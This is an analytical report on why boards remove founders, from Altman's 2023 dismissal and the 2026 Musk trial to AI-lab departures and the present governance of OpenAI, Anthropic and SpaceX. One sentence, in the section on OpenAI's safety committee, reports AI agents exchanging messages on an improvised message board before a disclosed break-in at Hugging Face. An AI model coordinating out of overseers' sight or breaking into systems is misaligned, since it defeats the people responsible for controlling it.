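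Molo then listed the four former colleagues who had testified against Altman. Altman said he did not know what they had said but did not agree with it. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that he refused to concede that the board had fired him for lying, and instead blamed miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. Molo also challenged Altman's 2023 testimony to the US Senate, in which Altman said he had no equity in OpenAI but did not mention his indirect interest through another company.

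Altman also questioned the board's stated reason. "I do have doubts that was the full reason," he said in Daily Journal's *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony* (2026), adding that the directors had asked him to come back the next morning. The invitation is good evidence that they had underestimated how much the company needed him, but much weaker evidence about whether he had been candid with them. Both sides agree that trust had broken down but disagree about whether Altman's dishonesty was the cause.

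The trial didn't settle this, because no court ruled on the merits of Musk's claims. On 18 May the jury took two hours to decide that he had sued after the three-year time limit. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed his claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment as untimely, according to Goldman (2026), *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. The jurors answered only questions about timing, according to The Decoder (2026).

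Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The judge had already said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding, which will make it harder to overturn. By 26 May his lawyers were preparing the appeal and a possible second phase on his antitrust claims, according to *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* (Swift, 2026). No appeal ruling had been reported by early December 2026.

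A win for Musk would not have settled the dispute about candor either, because the jury did not have to decide whether the directors were right to dismiss Altman in 2023. Musk asked the court to remove Altman, but his claims were about whether OpenAI's leaders had misused a charity.

### Sorting the grounds

Boards remove founders for disappointing results, bad conduct, exposing the company to legal trouble, losing credibility with the directors, or working against the organization's purpose. Most cases involve more than one of these reasons.

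| Case | Main ground | Other grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Apple, 1985 | Results | Conduct, in Jobs's feud with Sculley |
| Uber, 2017 | Conduct | Legal exposure |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Candor | Conduct toward executives, and purpose in the background |
| Nvidia, 2026 | Conduct | Candor and legal exposure |
| Mozilla, 2014 | None from the board | Public anger at a political donation |

Apple belongs under results because the directors had decided to take the Macintosh division from Jobs before he began lobbying them to remove Sculley. The feud made things worse, but the directors would have had much less reason to act if the division had met its targets.

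Conduct ranks first among the reasons at Uber because the legal trouble largely grew out of how the company and its chief executive behaved. There is also a case for candor, since Benchmark accused Kalanick of hiding problems from investors, but it did so in a lawsuit after he had resigned.

Nvidia is harder to classify because its chair cited both Huang's personal conduct and a lack of candor. Conduct is listed first because the board had set out to investigate the alleged relationships, and the question of candor arose from them. Someone who thinks the directors would have forgiven the relationships if Huang had been open about them could reasonably put candor first. Mozilla's board said it wanted to keep Brendan Eich, so the critics' objection to his donation should not count as the board's reason.

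The OpenAI board's main reason for removing Altman was a lack of candor. The announcement, the message to staff, the WilmerHale review and Toner's public statements all agree on this, although they come from opposing sides of the dispute. The mission made candor especially important to the directors because they had no shareholders or share price to signal trouble and relied on what Altman told them. But nobody has produced evidence that they would have removed a chief executive who pursued the same commercial strategy and kept them fully informed.

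The safety review shows how close the two grounds can be. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid as an expert witness, testified about a hypothetical version of it. He said that if a chief executive released a model without a safety review and falsely said that none was necessary, a board could not accept that even if the model turned out to be safe. On that reasoning, the false statement is serious whether or not anyone was in danger, and the old board could worry about Altman's account of a safety process without dismissing him over product safety.

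### Why the directors said so little

Toner gave her fullest public explanation six months after the dismissal, too late to influence the staff. During the crisis, even Murati pressed the directors for a better justification.

OpenAI's directors probably had several reasons to keep quiet. Much of their written evidence came from Murati, whom they had just made interim chief executive, and publishing it would have exposed her as a source. Sutskever had worried all along about leaks. Altman might also have sued over a detailed public accusation of dishonesty.

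*OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say* (Atkins, 2026) reported that some trial witnesses said the directors had followed bad legal advice, but that outside experts thought poor governance was the more likely cause. The publicly known facts favor the experts' view. The directors did have the power to dismiss Altman, so a lawyer who told them so was right. Lawyers also often advise clients to say as little as possible about a dismissal, which is sensible when the main danger is a lawsuit. In this case the main danger was that the staff would leave, and it was the directors' job to recognize that. But the legal advice has not become public, so it may have been worse than these examples suggest.

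### Would fuller disclosure have changed the outcome?

The reason a board gives for removing a chief executive affects how easily it can find allies. Apple's investors could read about its falling profits, and Uber's had months of newspaper reports about its scandals, so neither group had to take a director's word for what was wrong. A board that says it has lost trust in a chief executive is usually relying on private conversations, so people outside the board have to decide whom to believe. Most of OpenAI's staff knew Altman much better than they knew the outside directors.

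Individual examples of poor candor can also sound trivial. Toner said Altman always had an "innocuous-sounding explanation" for each incident, and Sutskever described his memo as a picture built "from a large number of small pieces of evidence." The directors could not easily have summarized such a case in a paragraph, and if they had published only one or two incidents, Altman could have explained those away too.

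A danger to the mission would have been even harder to prove, because the directors would have been predicting harm. If they had prevented it, they could never have shown that they were right.

Supporters of the execution view reply that the directors could have won by explaining themselves. They are partly right. The employees' letter complained specifically about the lack of evidence, and some late, reluctant signers might have held back if they had read about the attempt to remove Toner. The weekend message especially hurt the board because it ruled out the most serious explanations and offered almost no others. A private briefing for a few dozen senior people might have given the directors more time.

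But the two insiders who knew the evidence best did not stand by the decision. Murati had supplied much of it, yet she said she wanted Altman to remain chief executive. Sutskever wrote the memo and voted for the removal, then signed the letter demanding Altman's return three days after the announcement. If the full evidence didn't keep their support, a summary was unlikely to win over hundreds of people who also had money at stake.

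Later events support the same conclusion, though less strongly. Toner's account has been public since 2024 and the sworn testimony since May 2026, and Altman still runs OpenAI. When these came out, however, employees and investors had no immediate decision to make about him. At Nvidia, the chair explained publicly why Huang had left and Huang admitted to serious mistakes, but the directors reinstated him six days later.

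Fuller disclosure would therefore probably have lost Altman some signatures but not prevented his return. The directors would have had a better chance with verified evidence. Sutskever suggested in his memo that they speak to several employees, including Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, but he didn't know whether anyone had. Testimony from Kwon or Lightcap could have strengthened the case, or shown the directors that parts of it were wrong before they acted.

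An inquiry would have been risky for OpenAI's board. Uber's directors could spend almost four months investigating the company's workplace because the scandals were already public and Kalanick knew about the inquiry. OpenAI's directors suspected Altman of misleading them and manipulating the board, and anyone they interviewed might have told him. They had only four of the six votes, so they would have lost their majority if he had persuaded one of them to change sides.

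## Whether other AI companies followed OpenAI's pattern

OpenAI went through two leadership fights before it released ChatGPT, and neither ended with the board dismissing anyone. Elon Musk, a co-founder and its largest donor, lost a contest for control and resigned in February 2018. Almost three years later Dario Amodei, the vice president of research, quit and founded Anthropic with several colleagues.

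### Musk's bid for control, 2017–2018

By the summer of 2017, OpenAI's founders agreed that a nonprofit could not raise enough money for the computing they needed. They disagreed about who would control the for-profit company they planned to create. Musk wanted to own a majority of the shares and be chief executive, according to emails and messages that OpenAI (2024) published while he was suing it.

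In September Musk proposed a board on which he would choose four directors, while Altman, Brockman and Sutskever held three seats. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company," but that this would change quickly as the board grew to perhaps 16 people, when his four seats would give him a quarter of the votes. But under the terms in the same email, nobody could join or leave the board unless all but one of the existing directors agreed, so any two of Musk's directors could have stopped it from growing. Altman testified in 2026 that Musk said he wanted control only in the early days but would not sign a contract to that effect (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, 2026).

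On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that his terms could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI." In the same email they told Altman that they had not been able to fully trust his judgment during the talks, and did not understand why he wanted so much to be chief executive. Sutskever therefore had doubts about Altman at least six years before he voted to remove him.

The email also discussed whether people at an AI company gain more from leaving or from controlling the board. Musk had told Sutskever and Brockman that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed, arguing that once OpenAI was close to artificial general intelligence, "the company will be much more important than any individual." In November 2023 the staff's threat to leave defeated a board that included Sutskever, which supports Musk's view so far.

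Musk replied within ten minutes that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until the others committed to staying a nonprofit. Money was his main leverage. He gave about $38 million in all, far less than the $1 billion he had pledged, but according to Brockman's notes of one conversation, Musk said he had provided 70% of the cash donations.

That autumn Musk began pressing his co-founders to merge OpenAI into Tesla. They did not want to, and they considered either removing him from the board or quitting to start something of their own. In November 2017 Brockman wrote in his journal that "the true answer is that we want him out." Sutskever felt that it would be morally wrong to force Musk out, and they didn't. These details come from OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), and OpenAI chose what to publish while it was fighting Musk in court. But Brockman's entry is unflattering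 to OpenAI, which makes it more believable.

At the end of January 2018, Musk told the others that OpenAI was on course for certain failure against Google. He resigned the next month, saying he would pursue advanced AI at Tesla. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* describes the affair as a power struggle that led to Altman becoming chief executive. Altman testified that Musk's exit raised doubts about OpenAI's funding. He also said the exit boosted morale among employees who disliked Musk's "hardcore" approach, OPB reported. OpenAI found other investors, and Musk started a competitor, xAI, in 2023.

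Nobody took Musk's position from him, so this was not a founder ouster. It looks mostly like an ordinary quarrel between founders over shares and titles. Unusually, though, two of them turned down their biggest backer partly because they feared what he might do with the technology if they succeeded.

### The split that produced Anthropic, 2020

Amodei had a different kind of leverage because he led the team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3. A Wall Street Journal account republished by To Vima describes years of quarrels over power, credit and safety. In 2018 Amodei agreed to stay on condition that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge. He then learned that Altman had told those two they could fire Altman if they thought he was doing a bad job.

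On another occasion, Altman accused Amodei and his sister Daniela, also a senior employee, of encouraging colleagues to complain about him to the board, and said he had heard this from another executive. When Daniela called that executive into the room, the executive had no idea what he was talking about. Altman then denied having said it. The account relies on unnamed people at both companies and others close to their leaders, but the complaint resembles the one Murati and Sutskever made in 2023, that Altman told different people different things.

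Late in 2020 Altman went to Amodei's house to ask him to stay. Amodei wanted to report directly to the board and said he could not work with Brockman. Within weeks Amodei, his sister Daniela and nearly a dozen others had left. Daniela's husband, Holden Karnofsky, was on the board, but the dispute ended with the siblings' departure rather than Altman's.

OpenAI (2020) announced the split in friendly terms, saying it supported the new project, which would probably focus less on products and more on research. Amodei was blunter in June 2026, when Business Today (2026) quoted him asking why anyone would argue with people "when you don't have the same vision and you don't trust them." He cited differences over mission and a lack of trust, and the Journal's account adds personal rivalry. It is hard to say which mattered most.

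After the split, OpenAI and Anthropic each reached a valuation of more than $300 billion by early 2026. Amodei might have ended up running OpenAI, the company he had left. OpenAI's directors discussed a merger with Anthropic in November 2023, and Anthropic at first expressed "excitement," according to Drew in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*.

### Stability AI, where the founder had the votes

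Emad Mostaque founded Stability AI, the London company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. In 2022 the investment firms Coatue and Lightspeed led a $101 million investment valuing it at $1 billion. The relationship soured quickly, Mathews and Garfinkle (2024) report in *Inside the $1 billion love affair*. By the end of January 2023 Coatue's board representative was telling the company to find a new chief executive. In June Forbes published allegations that Mostaque had exaggerated his credentials and the company's partnerships, which he denied. Lightspeed later complained that figures it had received about the company's cash did not match earlier ones.

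Both firms gave up their places in the boardroom that autumn. On 24 October 2023, Coatue wrote to Stability's leaders demanding that Mostaque step down and that the company negotiate a sale. By November, Stability had held early talks with possible buyers, Fortune (2023) reported.

Coatue could not force Mostaque out. He told Mathews and Garfinkle that he had a majority of the votes and that there was no mechanism to remove him. He was more secure than Jobs or Kalanick had been, but he still resigned on 23 March 2024, five months after the letter.

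Stability AI was running out of money. In the first quarter of 2024 it reportedly took in less than $5 million, lost more than $30 million and owed cloud providers nearly $100 million, according to The Decoder's *Stability AI gets new CEO and funding*. Unlike OpenAI, it had no large technology company investing billions and supplying its computing. Senior staff kept leaving, and the leaked demand for Mostaque's resignation made recovery harder.

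Mostaque gave other reasons for his exit. Stability AI announced that he was leaving to pursue decentralized AI. VentureBeat reported that he pointed out his majority vote and presented his exit as a response to the concentration of power in AI. He also told Mathews and Garfinkle that there were better people to expand a business. He may have meant all of this, but the company needed money to pay its bills, and investors could decline to provide it while he stayed, even though he held a majority of the votes.

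New investors took over Stability AI in June 2024 and appointed Prem Akkaraju, who had run the visual effects company Weta Digital, as chief executive. By December he was saying that the company had no debt and that estranged investors had returned (Fortune, 2024). In August 2026 it raised another $76 million, partly from Coatue, whose co-founder Thomas Laffont joined the board (Stability AI, 2026). It now focuses on tools for music, games and entertainment.

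Of these cases, Stability is the closest to Uber and to an ordinary start-up in trouble. Investors lost confidence in the founder, the business needed cash, and he stepped down although he could legally have stayed. Unlike at OpenAI, the staff did not threaten to leave together to get him back, and no other company had offered to hire them all.

### Inflection's staff move to Microsoft

Four days before Mostaque resigned, Microsoft announced that it had hired several people from Inflection AI, which made the chatbot Pi. They included two of Inflection's three founders, chief executive Mustafa Suleyman and chief scientist Karén Simonyan. Britain's competition regulator found that Microsoft had hired almost all of Inflection's team.

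The CMA's regulatory decision, *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), describes how the deal worked. Microsoft offered the employees jobs and paid for a non-exclusive license to Inflection's technology. Inflection and its shareholders gave up any claims against Microsoft for hiring the team in return for another payment. Microsoft also extended Inflection's credit and agreed to provide temporary engineering help. MSPoweruser's *UK's CMA greenlights Microsoft's hire of Inflection top AI minds* (2024) put the price at $650 million.

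There is no public evidence that Inflection's board wanted Suleyman gone, or that he was fighting with it. Pi had attracted few users in Britain and was not gaining ground, and the CMA thought the company would have struggled to win customers from its rivals. In that respect Inflection resembles many start-ups that sell themselves when growth stalls. The remaining company continued under a new chief executive, Sean White, and turned to business customers.

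But the method closely resembled Microsoft's offer to OpenAI's staff four months earlier. Microsoft said it did not want to buy Inflection outright because it already had its own chatbot. The earlier offer had pressured OpenAI's board, while Microsoft paid Inflection's investors to agree.

The CMA decided that hiring a team with the relevant know-how can count as a merger even if the buyer acquires nothing else. By that reasoning, it could probably have reviewed a mass move from OpenAI to Microsoft too, but a review would have been little help to OpenAI's directors. The CMA did not rule on Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's staff until September 2024, almost six months after the hiring became public. It cleared the deal because Inflection had not been a strong enough competitor, which a regulator would have found much harder to conclude about OpenAI.

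### Companies that OpenAI's founders and executives started

By August 2024, only three of OpenAI's 11 original founders remained, according to a TechCrunch count cited by Fortune (2024). Sutskever had left in May, and Murati followed in September. Both had helped bring about Altman's removal, and after it failed, both started AI companies, which soon lost leaders too.

Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with Daniel Gross, its chief executive, and Daniel Levy. The company raised $1 billion within about three months, and a later investment reportedly valued it at $32 billion. In June 2025 it rejected Meta's offer to buy it. Meta then hired Gross, which it could do without the company's consent, and Sutskever replaced him as chief executive. Gross's departure doesn't seem to have deterred investors, since Nvidia announced in July 2026 that it would invest $5 billion.

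At Thinking Machines Lab, Murati has enough votes on the board to decide any question alone. She was one of two chief executives who lost the job at OpenAI in a single weekend, so the arrangement is understandable. She still runs the company, but her control of the board could not keep her colleagues from leaving. In January 2026 she announced that the company had parted ways with Barret Zoph, a co-founder and its chief technology officer. OpenAI said the same day that it was rehiring him, along with another co-founder, Luke Metz, and the researcher Sam Schoenholz. Both companies had a reason to present the split as their own decision, so it's unclear whether Zoph quit or Murati fired him.

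Musk founded xAI with 11 other people, and at least six had left by mid-February 2026. Kyle Kosic returned to OpenAI, and Igor Babuschkin left to start an investment firm. The departures happened over about two years and had different causes, including illness, so they were not a revolt. The company has since become part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company (Fortune, 2026). A co-founder who disagreed with Musk could not realistically have persuaded a board to replace him, so leaving was the obvious choice.

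### Leaving is more common than removal

| Case | Who wanted a change | Main leverage | Who left | What it most resembles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | Musk | His donations | Musk, who later founded xAI | A quarrel between founders, with fears about AGI added |
| OpenAI, 2020 | Amodei and his allies | Their research skills | About a dozen people, who founded Anthropic | OpenAI in 2023, in the complaints about trust and mission |
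| Stability AI, 2024 | Investors | Money the company needed | Mostaque | Uber |
| Inflection, 2024 | Its leaders and Microsoft | Jobs, and payments to investors | Almost the whole team, for Microsoft | The sale of a struggling start-up, by means of Microsoft's 2023 offer |
| Safe Superintelligence, 2025 | Meta | Its ability to hire | Gross, for Meta | Competition for scarce staff |
| Thinking Machines Lab, 2026 | Unclear | OpenAI's job offers | Three people, for OpenAI | Competition for scarce staff |
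| xAI, 2024–2026 | Varied | Their ability to find other work | At least six co-founders | A company that one founder dominates |

No board is known to have voted out a chief executive in these seven cases. Investors in Stability pressed for its chief executive's removal and got it without a vote. In most of the other cases, people joined or started a competitor, although Musk took five years to found his.

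That is a fair reason to think AI companies' conflicts end more often in departures than in dismissals, but it's less clear that AI companies are unusual in this. Wasserman found that boards initiated 73% of replacements of founders who were chief executives. Of the people who left in these cases, only Mostaque, Suleyman and Gross were chief executives. Amodei and Zoph worked under someone else, and subordinates at any company rarely have the power to replace their boss. The five employees who followed Jobs out of Apple in 1985 similarly left a company they didn't run.

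More money is available to people who leave now than when Jobs left Apple. Murati's company raised $2 billion in its first large funding round, and Sutskever's raised its first billion before it had a product. A researcher who distrusts a chief executive can spend months trying to win over directors, with a good chance of losing, or can leave and have a well-funded laboratory by the end of the year. Sutskever first tried to remove his chief executive through the board, then left. His case suggests that removal and departure are not always alternatives, since a failed attempt to remove a chief executive can lead to a departure.

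A board can't assume a dispute is over because the researchers involved have left. Amodei's departure spared OpenAI a fight in 2020, but it left Altman in charge and the complaints about him unresolved. OpenAI also lost some of the people most likely to support a board that acted on those complaints. It's unclear whether they would have changed the outcome in 2023.

Seven cases can't establish how often any of this happens. If boards dismissed the chief executive in a quarter of such conflicts, seven cases chosen at random would include no dismissal about 13% of the time (0.75⁷). If they did so in a third of conflicts, the figure would be about 6%.

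These are only the cases that made the news, though, and a famous researcher's move to a competitor is much more likely to be reported than a quiet dismissal at a small start-up. The list also leaves out some well-known departures. In 2024 Google hired the founders of the chatbot company Character.AI, and Amazon hired the chief executive of Adept, both under deals like Microsoft's with Inflection. Adding them would make departures look even more common, which shows how much the count depends on which companies are included.

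The cases are also not independent, because they involve many of the same people, who learned from the same conflicts. Five of the seven involve OpenAI or a company started by one of its founders or former executives, and Inflection's third founder, Reid Hoffman, was an OpenAI director until 2023. Murati's control of her board may be a direct response to what happened at OpenAI. If so, her company is partly a consequence of the 2023 crisis and not separate evidence about how AI companies behave.

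## Who can remove the chief executive at OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX now

At Thinking Machines Lab, Mira Murati made sure her fellow directors could never outvote her. Elon Musk has similar protection at SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Anthropic's founders share control of their board with a trust. Sam Altman still has no votes of his own at OpenAI, but new rules have made him harder to dismiss than in 2023.

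### OpenAI's two boards

In October 2025 the OpenAI nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and its business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation. Directors of this type of for-profit company must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests.

The Foundation controls the company through special shares called Class N stock. While it holds this stock, only its board can appoint the company's directors, and the board can also remove them, according to the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the state's signed agreement with OpenAI. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to sell itself, change its mission or create new shares that can vote on directors.

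These powers don't depend on the size of the Foundation's stake. It could sell its entire 26% and still choose the board, as Bracy (2026) pointed out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*. Microsoft received about 27% in the restructuring, which left roughly 47% for employees and other investors. New share sales may have changed these percentages since. At the end of 2025 the Foundation held equity worth about $140 billion and rights to further shares worth another $27 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

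Other shareholders can remove directors only by a two-thirds vote, and they can't remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months, as Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) explains. If each share carries one vote, the Foundation, with 26%, needs allies holding a little over 7% of the shares to block a removal. If it sold its shares, it would lose that defense but would still choose the replacements for any directors removed.

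Under bylaws that OpenAI adopted in October 2025, dismissing the chief executive requires the votes of two-thirds of the company's directors who are not employees. Previously, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough. This account comes from an analysis by David Schizer, Musk's expert witness, which *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (Drecksler, 2026) summarized during the trial.

According to that summary, Schizer thought Altman would need only two other directors to support him to keep his job. This seems to count Altman's own vote, which the rule excludes because he is an employee. In May 2026 the company had seven voting directors, including Altman, so dismissing him took four of the other six votes, and three allies could block it. OpenAI added two directors in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince. If nobody has left since, dismissing him now takes six of the other eight votes,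 and three allies could still block it.

The two-thirds rule would not have prevented Altman's removal in 2023, because all three non-employee directors voted to remove him. The rule protects him more on a larger board, where non-employee directors are more likely to disagree.

The Foundation could break a deadlock by replacing company directors who protect the chief executive, but the two boards have almost the same members. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, is the only Foundation director who does not also sit on the company's board. OpenAI had until late October 2026 to name a second such director and had not done so by September, according to a progress report by Not For Private Gain (2026). Vélez and Vince, who joined both boards, each run a company that is a prominent OpenAI customer.

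Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) judged that the events of November 2023 could recur in theory, but that Altman had made this extremely unlikely because the nonprofit's board was "much more tightly under his control." Because the company's and the Foundation's boards overlap, directors who have failed to notice a problem at the company are unlikely to notice it when they meet as the Foundation, though the overlap doesn't establish that they take Altman's side.

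### What the attorneys general secured

The attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring in return for many commitments, several of which would matter in a dispute over the chief executive.

- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, and not what shareholders might lose.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation. It can halt the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
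- The committee's chair may not be a director of the company, but can attend all of its board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.
- Most of the company's directors must be independent, although the board itself decides who counts as independent.
- The Foundation must give California at least 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the company or weaker Class N rights.

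The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists similar terms and a broader one, advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance."

Directors can use the committee's power over releases as a step between a private complaint and a dismissal. If they doubt what the chief executive has told them about a model, they can stop its release and leave the chief executive in place while they find out more. Kolter testified at the 2026 trial that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice, that its requests for more data had caused other delays, and that nobody had objected.

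But the committee can act only on problems it knows about. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. OpenAI's staff had noticed agents exchanging messages on an improvised message board as early as May 2026, two months before the company disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI has not said whether anyone told the committee about such early signs. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization," which is hard to reconcile with the role the attorneys general gave the nonprofit.

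### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026). Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, describes the company's five kinds of common stock.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on |
|---|---|---|
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors |
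| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the other directors |
| E | Employees, except the co-founders | A few limited matters |
| A | Public shareholders, among others | General matters, with one vote per share |
| N | Mainly "strategic business partners" | Almost nothing |

Anthropic's Class N has the same name as OpenAI's but does nearly the opposite. It keeps investors that also do business with Anthropic, such as computing suppliers, out of votes on the board.

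The Long-Term Benefit Trust has five trustees, who choose their own successors. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trust could at first elect one of Anthropic's five directors, and was to elect three as time passed or the company raised more money. Lawyers call it a purpose trust because the trustees manage it to achieve an aim rather than to benefit particular people.

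The founders' Class F stock is a single share whose number of votes adjusts automatically. If all the other shares together have *V* votes on a general matter, the Class F share has:

(0.501 / 0.499) × *V* ≈ 1.004*V*

The Anthropic founders' voting stock always carries slightly more votes than all other shares combined, however much stock the company issues. It carries no claim on profits, so the founders' votes, unlike Zuckerberg's at Meta, don't depend on how much of the company they own. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and they can all do so and keep control, as Lichtenberg (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

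The founders' 50.1% vote ends once their holding company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days, so five of the seven would have to leave first. The trust's right to elect most of the board has no end date, but shareholders can change the arrangement. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the rules as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees vote with them. He expects the founders to run Anthropic largely as they wish while enough of them stay, and the trust to run it after that.

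Dario Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive and one of its directors, and his sister Daniela chairs the board. Boards can usually dismiss a chief executive even where founders hold extra votes, according to a Reuters story in the Deccan Chronicle. The summary of voting rights at the front of Anthropic's prospectus makes no exception for the chief executive. If the usual majority rule applies, the directors elected by the trust could dismiss Dario Amodei without the support of anyone the founders chose. A bylaw like OpenAI's two-thirds rule would make dismissing him harder.

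### Musk's veto at SpaceX

SpaceX's ordinary Class A shares carry one vote each, and its Class B shares, held by insiders, carry ten. Musk has 85% of all the votes, according to Axios' *Musk declares himself CEO for life* (2026), and about 91.6% of the Class B shares.

Musk has enough votes to replace any board that dismissed him, but SpaceX's rules also prevent the board from dismissing him in the first place. Only a majority of Class B shares, voting separately, can remove him as chief executive, chairman or director. He is therefore safe from a surprise board vote like the one that removed Altman in 2023. Meta's directors, by contrast, could in theory dismiss Zuckerberg, although he could then replace them.

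Musk's share of Class B is likely to grow, because Class B shares that other insiders sell turn into one-vote Class A shares unless he buys them. If the other holders kept all their shares, he would have to sell about 91% of his own to lose his majority of the class.

Three officials responsible for large public pension funds in New York and California objected to SpaceX's reported rules before its filing came out. In a joint letter, *Letter to SpaceX re*, Levine, DiNapoli and Frost called the rules more restrictive than those at Meta, Alphabet or Snap. They expected Musk to have about 79% of the votes with about 42% of the equity, and complained that he "essentially" could not be fired "without his own consent." His final share of the votes was higher than they expected.

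### When directors lose trust over safety

Suppose most of the outside directors at each company conclude that the chief executive falsely told them a new model had passed a safety review.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who votes on dismissal | The company's non-employee directors, by two-thirds | Normally the whole board, by majority | Class B shareholders |
| Who can block it | Three of the eight outside directors | One or more of the trust's directors, if they side with the founders | Musk |
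| Who appoints directors | The Foundation's board | The trust appoints most, and the founders control the rest | Musk, through his votes |
| Who else can intervene | Two-thirds of shareholders, who can remove up to a third of the board in a year | Founders and employees together, by overruling the trust | Nobody inside the company |

At OpenAI, six of the eight outside directors would have to vote for dismissal. If only five did, they could turn to the Foundation's board, where Kolter also has a vote. If he joined them, they would have six of its ten votes. If a simple majority is enough there, they could remove one of the outside directors protecting Altman, and their five votes would then be more than two-thirds of the remaining seven. Altman would probably hear about the plan, since he sits on both boards.

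The directors would also need to know whether they could consider the financial damage. If dismissing a chief executive who misled them about a safety review counts as a safety decision, they must disregard shareholders' losses, however large. In 2023 OpenAI's directors had to base a similar argument on the nonprofit's purpose, but the company's own charter now includes this duty. OpenAI has not explained publicly how broadly it interprets "safety and security." Directors who wanted to keep Altman could call the matter a personnel decision, which would let them consider shareholders' losses.

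If Altman were dismissed, OpenAI's shareholders could not directly vote him back in. They could remove at most three of the nine voting directors within a year, and only the Foundation could appoint the replacements. The attorneys general could in principle act against Foundation directors who knowingly left the company to people undermining its mission. But they might well learn of a dismissal from the news, because it isn't on California's list of events that require notice.

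Of the classic ousters, Jobs's removal from Apple is the most likely to recur at OpenAI. Altman could also lose his position if enough directors turned against him, and he has no shares he could use to replace them. The new rules don't stop OpenAI's staff and suppliers from demanding his return again. But a dismissal would be more likely to last than the one in 2023 if the committee had first stopped the model's release and documented why, because the staff would have evidence to look at and the directors would have had time to check it.

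Anthropic's trustees have more power over a hesitant board. They can remove directors they have elected, so they could replace any who refused to act against Amodei. If the trust's directors voted together, the founders' side could not outvote them. Their majority might be narrow, though. On a board of seven with four directors from the trust, one defector could be enough to keep him in his job.

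If the board dismissed Amodei, the founders and employees could try to overrule the trust. OpenAI's employees had to threaten to leave because they had no vote. Anthropic's employees have their own class of stock, so they could carry out a similar revolt partly through a formal vote. A vote would be less destructive than a walkout and might be easier to start, since nobody would have to quit. The trustees would need to persuade the staff as well as the board, and Amodei's six co-founders might dispute their evidence.

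The nearest precedent for Anthropic is Uber after Kalanick's resignation, when he still had his votes and his say over board seats. Amodei could likewise remain a director after being dismissed, because the founders control the seats that the trust doesn't fill. He would also still help decide how their holding company casts its 50.1% of the vote, unless dismissal also ended his place in it. His position would be weaker than Kalanick's if the other founders agreed with the board, since he does not control that vote alone.

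SpaceX's directors could investigate Musk, ask him to resign, or resign in protest and say why. They could not dismiss him, and he could replace them at a shareholder vote, so neither the Apple case nor the 2023 removal at OpenAI could happen there. Of the older patterns, only Kalanick's still fits, because he resigned when he could legally have refused. Musk would have to face pressure that his votes couldn't relieve, such as a severe shortage of cash, which Emad Mostaque faced at Stability AI despite his majority. A false statement about safety wouldn't create that kind of pressure unless customers, lenders or the government reacted to it.

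### Protection for safety or for founders?

Anthropic defends its structure by arguing that the people who choose most of its directors should not profit from its success. It says the trust's rules are meant to "insulate the Trustees from financial interest" so that they can balance the public's interests with those of stockholders. A director chosen by these trustees can vote to delay a profitable model without worrying that investors will vote for someone else.

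Gill Whitehead and Vicki Nash (2026) see the same arrangements as a retreat from accountability. Their Fortune commentary, *The resignation of Jensen Huang marks the end of an era*, appeared on 16 November 2026, between Huang's resignation from Nvidia and his return. They presented Nvidia, which has a single class of shares, as a company whose board could still hold its founder to account, and warned that such boards were becoming rarer, particularly in AI. A record 36% of new American listings in the first half of 2026 had more than one class of shares. SpaceX and Anthropic also used stock exchange exemptions for "controlled companies," which let SpaceX operate without an independent board and gave Anthropic more freedom in selecting directors.

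They object that Anthropic's structure entrenches both the founders and the trust. Public investors can't make the board pursue either profit or the public benefit.

Nvidia turned out to be an awkward example because many of its investors wanted Huang back, as OpenAI's had wanted Altman, and the board reinstated him a week after the article appeared. When a chief executive has misled the board about safety but sales are growing fast, ordinary shareholders will probably want to keep that person. Giving shareholders more votes at Anthropic could therefore make it harder for the trust's directors to act, which is close to Anthropic's own argument.

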